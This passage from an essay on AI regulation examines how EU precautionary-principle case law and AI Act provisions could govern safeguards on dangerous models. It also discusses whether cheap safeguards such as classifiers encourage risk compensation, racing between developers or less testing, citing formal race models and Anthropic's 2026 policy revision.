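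The Commission lost most of the fipronil case because it had not compared the consequences of restricting the substance with those of not restricting it. The judges held that this omission breached the precautionary principle. They did not find that fipronil was safe. A ban on selling treated seeds survived only because BASF, the company that sued, did not sell such seeds and so could not challenge it.

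If the same principle applied to AI, a regulator that ordered a broad biology classifier would have to consider what virologists and drug designers would lose, but it could still conclude that the protection justified the loss. Judges would rarely redo that weighing, because the courts allow EU institutions wide discretion on complex scientific questions and step in only for clear errors.

The judges also held in the full neonicotinoid judgment, published by BAILII, that neither adopting nor relaxing a preventive measure may depend on proof that there is no risk at all, because such proof is generally impossible. A regulator therefore could not keep a safeguard in place until a developer proved its model harmless. It would have to accept evidence that the remaining risk was tolerable.

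### A template for AI

These rules translate into four requirements for a precautionary designation. The first is a minimum of evidence. Whoever designates a model should name the dangerous ability, describe how it could lead to harm, and cite at least one test result or observation from that model or a close relative. Being unable to rule out a danger would not be enough without a reason to suspect it.

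The second is to use the least restrictive measure that gives adequate protection. Take the limit of 50 on expected harm from the earlier example of a tolerable-risk rule. With staged access as a further option, the measures a regulator could impose are:

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Least restrictive adequate measure |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | None |
| 5% to 12.5% | Classifier |
| 12.5% to 33% | Staged access |
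| Above 33% | Withholding |

This rule can conflict with the cost formula. At a probability of 10%, the classifier leaves an expected harm of 40 and costs 10, for a total of 50. Staged access leaves 15 and costs 30, for a total of 45. Staged access has the lower total, but the regulator could not impose it because the less restrictive classifier already brings the harm below the limit. The regulator would first have to lower the limit, for example to 20. The level of protection that politicians choose therefore largely determines what counts as proportionate, and they should choose it openly, before they know which model it will affect.

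The third requirement is a review date. EU law ties review to new evidence, which works if somebody is producing that evidence. For AI, it would be safer to also fix in advance a date and the results that would decide the outcome. The safeguard should be reviewed on that date rather than expire automatically. If it expired automatically, a developer could get rid of it by postponing its tests.

Finally, a named party must produce the missing evidence. EU law already requires this of pesticide manufacturers, who must show that a substance is acceptable before they can sell it. For AI, the obvious choice is the developer, which has access to the model without its safeguards and can pay for the tests. If the safeguards stay on until the evidence is available, a developer that wants to remove them has a reason to test. It would have a reason to avoid finding evidence of danger if that evidence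 triggered expensive measures. Even with the safeguards already on, the developer would prefer a reassuring result, so an independent laboratory should choose the tests or repeat them.

### Classification and reassessment in the AI Act

Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act contain parts of this template. A general-purpose model enters the "systemic risk" category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

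When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers criteria such as the model's size and training data, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The number of users affects how much harm a model could do if it has a dangerous ability, but not whether it has one, so it belongs in L, not p.

Training compute is weak evidence of danger, but the first duties it triggers are to notify the Commission and gather more information, which fits the idea that light measures need less evidence. The risk-reduction and security duties that follow can cost much more, although how much a developer must do depends partly on the risks it finds.

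A developer can rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission by showing, with sufficiently substantiated arguments, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are insufficient, the model stays in the category, so doubt counts against the developer, as it does for a pesticide manufacturer. In 2000 the Commission said that regulators could shift the burden of proof case by case but should not make this a general rule. The AI Act shifts it for every model above the threshold, though developers can sell those models without waiting for approval.

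The provision on review is weaker. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission has no duty to review each designation by a fixed date. The procedure also covers only models that the Commission designated, not those that crossed the compute threshold. Because a model's training compute never falls, the developer of a model above the threshold depends mainly on its initial rebuttal or on the Commission raising the threshold.

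### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

In the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security, signatories recognise the precautionary principle's importance for systemic risks that they cannot yet assess fully because scientific data are missing or poor. Under the Code, developers should therefore take account of where adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. Anthropic similarly relied on its expectations about future models when it declared its research threshold met.

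Extrapolation of this kind goes further than the antibiotics case, in which the court wanted evidence of a real risk. A measured trend in a model family's test scores would probably count as evidence, but a forecast without data looks more like the conjecture the judges ruled out. The Code refers to precaution in its introductory principles rather than its commitments, so the reference guides how signatories read their duties without adding a separate one. The same introduction says that their efforts should be proportionate to the risk.

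Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If such an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", a standard close to the minimum evidence the courts require, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

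The Act does not set a higher standard of evidence for withdrawing a model than for lighter orders. Any higher standard has to come from the general requirement of proportionality, and after the fipronil judgment the Commission would be unwise to order a withdrawal without first weighing its consequences. No fine or withdrawal under these powers appears to be on public record yet, so nobody knows how cautiously the Commission will use them.

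### Provisional measures that last for decades

The EU's record gives developers good reason to doubt that provisional safeguards will be temporary. The National Agricultural Law Center summarises the early history of the dispute over six growth hormones. In 2003 the EU banned one of them permanently and the other five provisionally, and the provisional ban has lasted more than 20 years. The Council called its 1998 antibiotics ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research. It never readmitted virginiamycin, one of the banned antibiotics, and by 2006 the EU had banned all antibiotics as growth promoters.

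The neonicotinoid restrictions also became stricter. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* reports that in April 2018 national experts approved a Commission proposal to extend them to all field crops, exempting only permanent greenhouses. A review can properly end in a stricter rule, since new evidence may point to a larger risk. But officials, like managers at an AI company, risk blame mainly for lifting a measure, so a vague promise to review it does little to justify imposing it early.

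### Models that change faster than reviews

The antibiotics case took three years and nine months from the ban to the judgment, and the pesticide cases took about five years. The antibiotics ban stayed in force during the case because the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend it in 1999, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh public health.

Few AI models stay at the frontier for even a year. If the Commission had designated Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026, Anthropic could not have requested a reassessment until December, by which time it had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Winning in court several years later would help little if nobody still used the model. Slow review also harms the public if a regulator takes eight months to assess a dangerous model, as long as EFSA took to assess the pesticides. By comparison, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical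 rating in 25 days.

A regulator could deal with this by reviewing safeguards and model families instead of single models. It might check every six months whether a biology classifier still blocks the right requests, given what current models can do, and apply the result to every model that uses the classifier. The judgment on bacitracin zinc gives some support for treating similar products together. But the evidence about a family goes out of date when a new model is much more capable than the last. The Appellate Body accepted in 2008 that new findings can make evidence insufficient after scientists had thought it adequate. A better way of drawing out a model's abilities could likewise make the evidence for an earlier finding of safety insufficient.

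### Evidence that only the developer has

Independent scientists can buy a pesticide and test it on bees, and studies that raised new concerns helped start the review of neonicotinoids. Outsiders can usually test an AI model only with its safeguards on, as was the case with Fable 5, so they can show that a safeguard sometimes fails but struggle to show that the model was wrongly designated as dangerous.

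This leaves the developer with nearly all the evidence on both sides, and it can have motives both to hide danger and to leave a harmless model designated. Making the developer produce the evidence therefore works only if somebody else can check the results. The Commission could do this through its power to inspect a model, provided it has enough skilled staff or hires outside experts. The biologists and security researchers harmed by false alarms should also have a say. The 2000 Communication supports this, since it asks regulators to involve all interested parties as fully as possible when they compare measures. Article 52, by contrast, lets only the developer request a reassessment.

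### Whether the principle is too vague

Janssen and van Asselt point out that the precautionary principle has no clear, universally accepted definition, which makes it hard for courts to judge whether a regulator has used it legitimately. The Commission conceded in 2000 that the EU treaty mentions the principle without defining it, and left its meaning partly to the courts. If the principle only required regulators to avoid risk, it would not help them decide whether to restrict a model, because restricting one carries risks too. For example, hospitals could lose a tool for defending their software.

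Defenders of the principle can reply that the conditions supply what the principle alone lacks. Their best evidence is the fipronil case, which the Commission lost because it had not compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting. That comparison also addresses the problem that acting and not acting both carry risks. Japan's defeat at the WTO shows that the duty to review a measure can also be enforced.

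The reply is convincing about procedure. A court can tell whether a regulator consulted scientists, compared consequences and looked for new evidence. It has much less basis for judging whether a risk is acceptable or what counts as a reasonable period before review. The antibiotics case shows how much discretion a court may allow, since the Council overruled its own scientific committee and still won. For AI, someone still has to set numbers for the tolerable harm and the date of review, which are the most contested quantities. A framework that promises "proportionate" and "provisional" safeguards without specifying these has adopted few of the constraints of EU law, even though it uses the same terms.

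## Whether cheap safeguards lead to complacency

A safeguard that works as designed can still leave the public less safe if it changes how people behave. People may take more risks once they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation. A low-cost measure may also replace a stronger one that the risk would justify. A developer that takes precautions routinely may stop investigating whether its models are dangerous. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

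### Taking more risk when protected

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for risk compensation in a 1975 study of the safety features that US law had required in new cars since the 1960s. He concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers responded to the extra protection by taking more risks, and that some of the harm had moved from people in cars to pedestrians.

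A complete offset of this kind seems unusual. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, writes that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, and gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples.

A partial offset would not weaken the case for a classifier much. If riskier behaviour cancelled a third of the classifier's protection in the running example, its action threshold would rise from 1.7% to 2.5%. For a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, the classifier would still be worth using unless the offset exceeded two-thirds.

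The offset could be larger for AI than for cars, because a reckless driver may die in a crash, while most of the harm from a misused model falls on people outside the company that released it. Modeling Cooperation lists harm to outsiders, weak regulation and competition as conditions that make risk compensation worse.

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how a safeguard can lead a developer to accept more exposure. The broad classifiers on Fable 5 let the company offer the public a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, which it had restricted two months earlier. This was hardly complacency, since the company made the choice deliberately and it had large benefits for users.

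### Models of a race

Robert Trager and four co-authors built a formal model of how companies choose between safety and performance, and Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive tool. In the model, a company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system. When a research breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, the companies give up some of the added safety for more performance to beat their rivals, and competition can lead them to give up all of it.

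Total risk rises above its original level only if the breakthrough works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. If companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, they cannot use the gain to push it further, so any safety improvement reduces risk.

Risk rises in a wider range of cases in a related model, from the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). Two rival states race to use a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge starts at level 1 or 2 and may rise by one level in each period. A state can wait, or it can use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most capable version it can use is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster, which harms both states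 and is worse than losing. A state that reaches level 3 can win without any risk, which is a reason to wait.

In one of their examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts a level ahead. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the example's values for the safest stable outcome.

| Disaster risk each time a state uses its most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
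|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wait, then use a less capable version if they draw level | About 4% |
| 15% | Use their most capable versions at once | About 16% |
| 6% | Use their most capable versions at once | About 6% |

Cutting the risk of the most capable version from 25% to 15% quadruples the overall danger, because neither state is then willing to wait. Further cuts reduce the overall danger, but even when the version's risk is 6%, the overall danger is higher than it was at 25%.

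Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs when the less capable version is safe enough and moderately effective. Risk rises when an improvement leads the states to switch from caution to full use. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most dangerous versions already, so safety improvements are more likely to help when hostility is high. The jump is probably sudden partly because Stafford and colleagues assume that the technology comes in only a few versions, so a state cannot become slightly less cautious.

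*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms instead of states. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur at rate λ. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

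The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If the hazard is constant, pacing is stable when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and racing is stable when

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

With α at 2 and β at 1, the stable strategies are:

| Hazard when ahead of safety | Safety advances at half of top speed | Safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing |
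| 0.7 | Either | Pacing |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Pacing |

When safety advances at half speed, a safeguard that cuts the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4 can turn two careful firms into racing ones. Firms that pace themselves from the start face no risk of disaster, so the safeguard would make them less safe. But if safety advances at nine-tenths speed instead, pacing is stable and racing is unstable at a hazard of 0.4. Whether low-cost safeguards encourage a race therefore depends partly on whether work on them also speeds up research into stronger protection.

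These models show only that the effect is possible. The closest evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This finding supports the assumption that competition affects how much risk people take, but the experiment did not test whether a safety improvement makes them take more risk.

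In all three models, total risk can rise only if competitors were holding back for fear of a disaster. AI companies would lose little from most misuse of their models, so fear of misuse probably restrains them less than fear of a disaster restrains the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If AI companies are already racing, better safeguards should reduce risk. The exceptions are cases like Mythos Preview and OpenAI's pause over Astra, where a developer held back.

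### Displacing a stronger measure

Under the cost formula, a developer with a classifier needs a higher probability of danger to justify withholding a model. Using the classifier instead of withholding the model is justified if the classifier is good enough. It is a problem when the risk is high enough to justify stronger measures and the developer still relies on the classifier.

Critics can point to Anthropic's policy change of February 2026, which kept the company's existing safeguards but dropped its general commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, mainly accuses the company of breaking promises, but his account also supports the displacement objection. He writes that many people who feared AI had regarded the old policy as a compromise: they could accept development for the time being because Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind.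 He quotes a critic, Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not.

On this view, Anthropic got public support for developing its models by making a promise about the future, then kept only the easy part. It still has protection against amateurs and criminals, but no longer promises to stop until it has protection against states. The old policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. thezvi reads the new policy as letting Anthropic cross a threshold first. He also worries about losing the pressure that came from having to stop, and expects other developers to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have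 been a credible warning and might have prompted collective action. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway.

Defenders reply that Anthropic would not have paused under the old policy either, because that policy's exception for less careful competitors had already made every commitment conditional. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective protection if it could do so at a similar cost.

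Defenders can also argue that low-cost measures make stronger ones easier to introduce. Anthropic had warned when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next models might need the ASL-3 protections, and by activating them early for Opus 4 it gained practice with them "before we needed them". Without that practice, a company would have to build its first serious defences when failure was most dangerous. The adviser who led the policy revision says that, in his experience, regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do, so a low-cost measure that companies adopt today can become a legal minimum later.

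How much protection was lost by dropping the promise depends on how likely a pause was. In the running example, withholding a dangerous model prevents 35 percentage points more of the harm than the classifier does. If there was a 5% chance that Anthropic would have paused when it should, dropping the promise reduced protection by 1.75 points, and if the chance was 50%, by 17.5 points. But a promise can also be useful without a pause. If the fear of having to stop would have pushed staff to raise the classifier's protection from 60% to 65%, removing that pressure loses 5 points, which is more than the loss from giving up a 5% chance of a pause. The defenders' argument that a pause was unlikely doesn't address this part of the criticism.

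There is little evidence that the safeguards caused Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic blamed competition, which would have made pausing a disadvantage with or without classifiers. OpenAI had used similar safeguards for a year when it paused work on Astra, so having low-cost measures does not prevent a company from taking stronger ones. The safeguards may have made the change easier to defend, since Anthropic could truthfully say that its current protections remained.

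### Investigating less

The cost formula gives a developer a reason to investigate less. If a classifier costs little to run, the developer saves little by proving that the model is harmless and doesn't need it. But the tests that could prove this would also show when the classifier was no longer enough, so a developer who skips them might not find out.

Suppose a developer adds the classifier to a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, stops testing, and does the same with each later model. After several generations, the probability that a new model is dangerous has risen to 30%. The classifier's total expected cost is now 130, compared with 75 for staged access. Switching to staged access would have saved the developer 55, but it has no test results that would show this.

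Companies' records are mixed. When Anthropic designated Opus 4, it promised to keep evaluating the model's ability to help with weapons, and it also had to rule out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. OpenAI, by contrast, has carried its biology designation from model to model.

Designation therefore seems to shift a developer's attention to the next threshold more than it ends investigation. That is the right priority for public safety, because failing to notice that a model has crossed the next threshold could leave people badly protected. But a designation that nobody re-examines may keep hindering the work of biologists and security researchers.

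### Remedies and their weak points

A developer can guard against displacement by stating in advance what would make it adopt stronger measures. It might promise to restrict a model to approved users if outside testers find a universal jailbreak in less than 200 hours. But the company can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did, or avoid making the finding that would trigger the measure. It will be more tempted to do either if the next step is a pause lasting years, so it is more likely to keep to a series of smaller steps. The adviser similarly concluded from Anthropic's experience that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

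In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. But a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer it can hide this progress, the more tempting it is to speed up. To sustain pacing, companies would therefore need to disclose the capabilities of their internal models, the information they most want to keep from competitors.

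An expiry date can stop a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent by default. The safeguard should stay in place, but the developer's permission to rely on it alone should expire, so that the developer has to restrict access further unless it produces new evidence. If good tests don't settle whether the model is dangerous, this rule could impose heavy restrictions on a harmless model, and whoever enforces it will face pressure to grant repeated extensions.

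Continued testing after designation directly addresses the loss of information. It should include further checks on the original finding, attacks on the safeguards, and tests for the next capability threshold. But testers are scarce, and a newer model always seems more urgent. A developer could reserve staff for this work, much as Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

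Outside reviewers have less reason than the company to accept a convenient answer, but to be useful they must be able to examine the company's judgements about risk. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provided for a yearly independent check on whether the company had followed its main procedures, but a company can follow every procedure and still accept too much risk. The policy required independent review of a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant amount from the published version. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do more. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could have helped to create such organisations by promising to work with them.

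Finally, developers can publish the risk that remains after they apply their safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must do this every three to six months, explain why it went ahead, and cover internal models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by saying that it adds little to the risk others already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Publication can also influence decisions inside the company. The adviser recalls that when colleagues proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next public update.

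However, publication doesn't oblige a developer to act on the risk, and the developer writes the report itself. Readers may also get used to reports that repeatedly describe a serious but tolerated danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of these measures' long-term effectiveness is limited. A regulator could make publication more effective by setting the level of remaining risk at which a developer must add protection, so that the company reporting the risk doesn't also decide whether it is acceptable.
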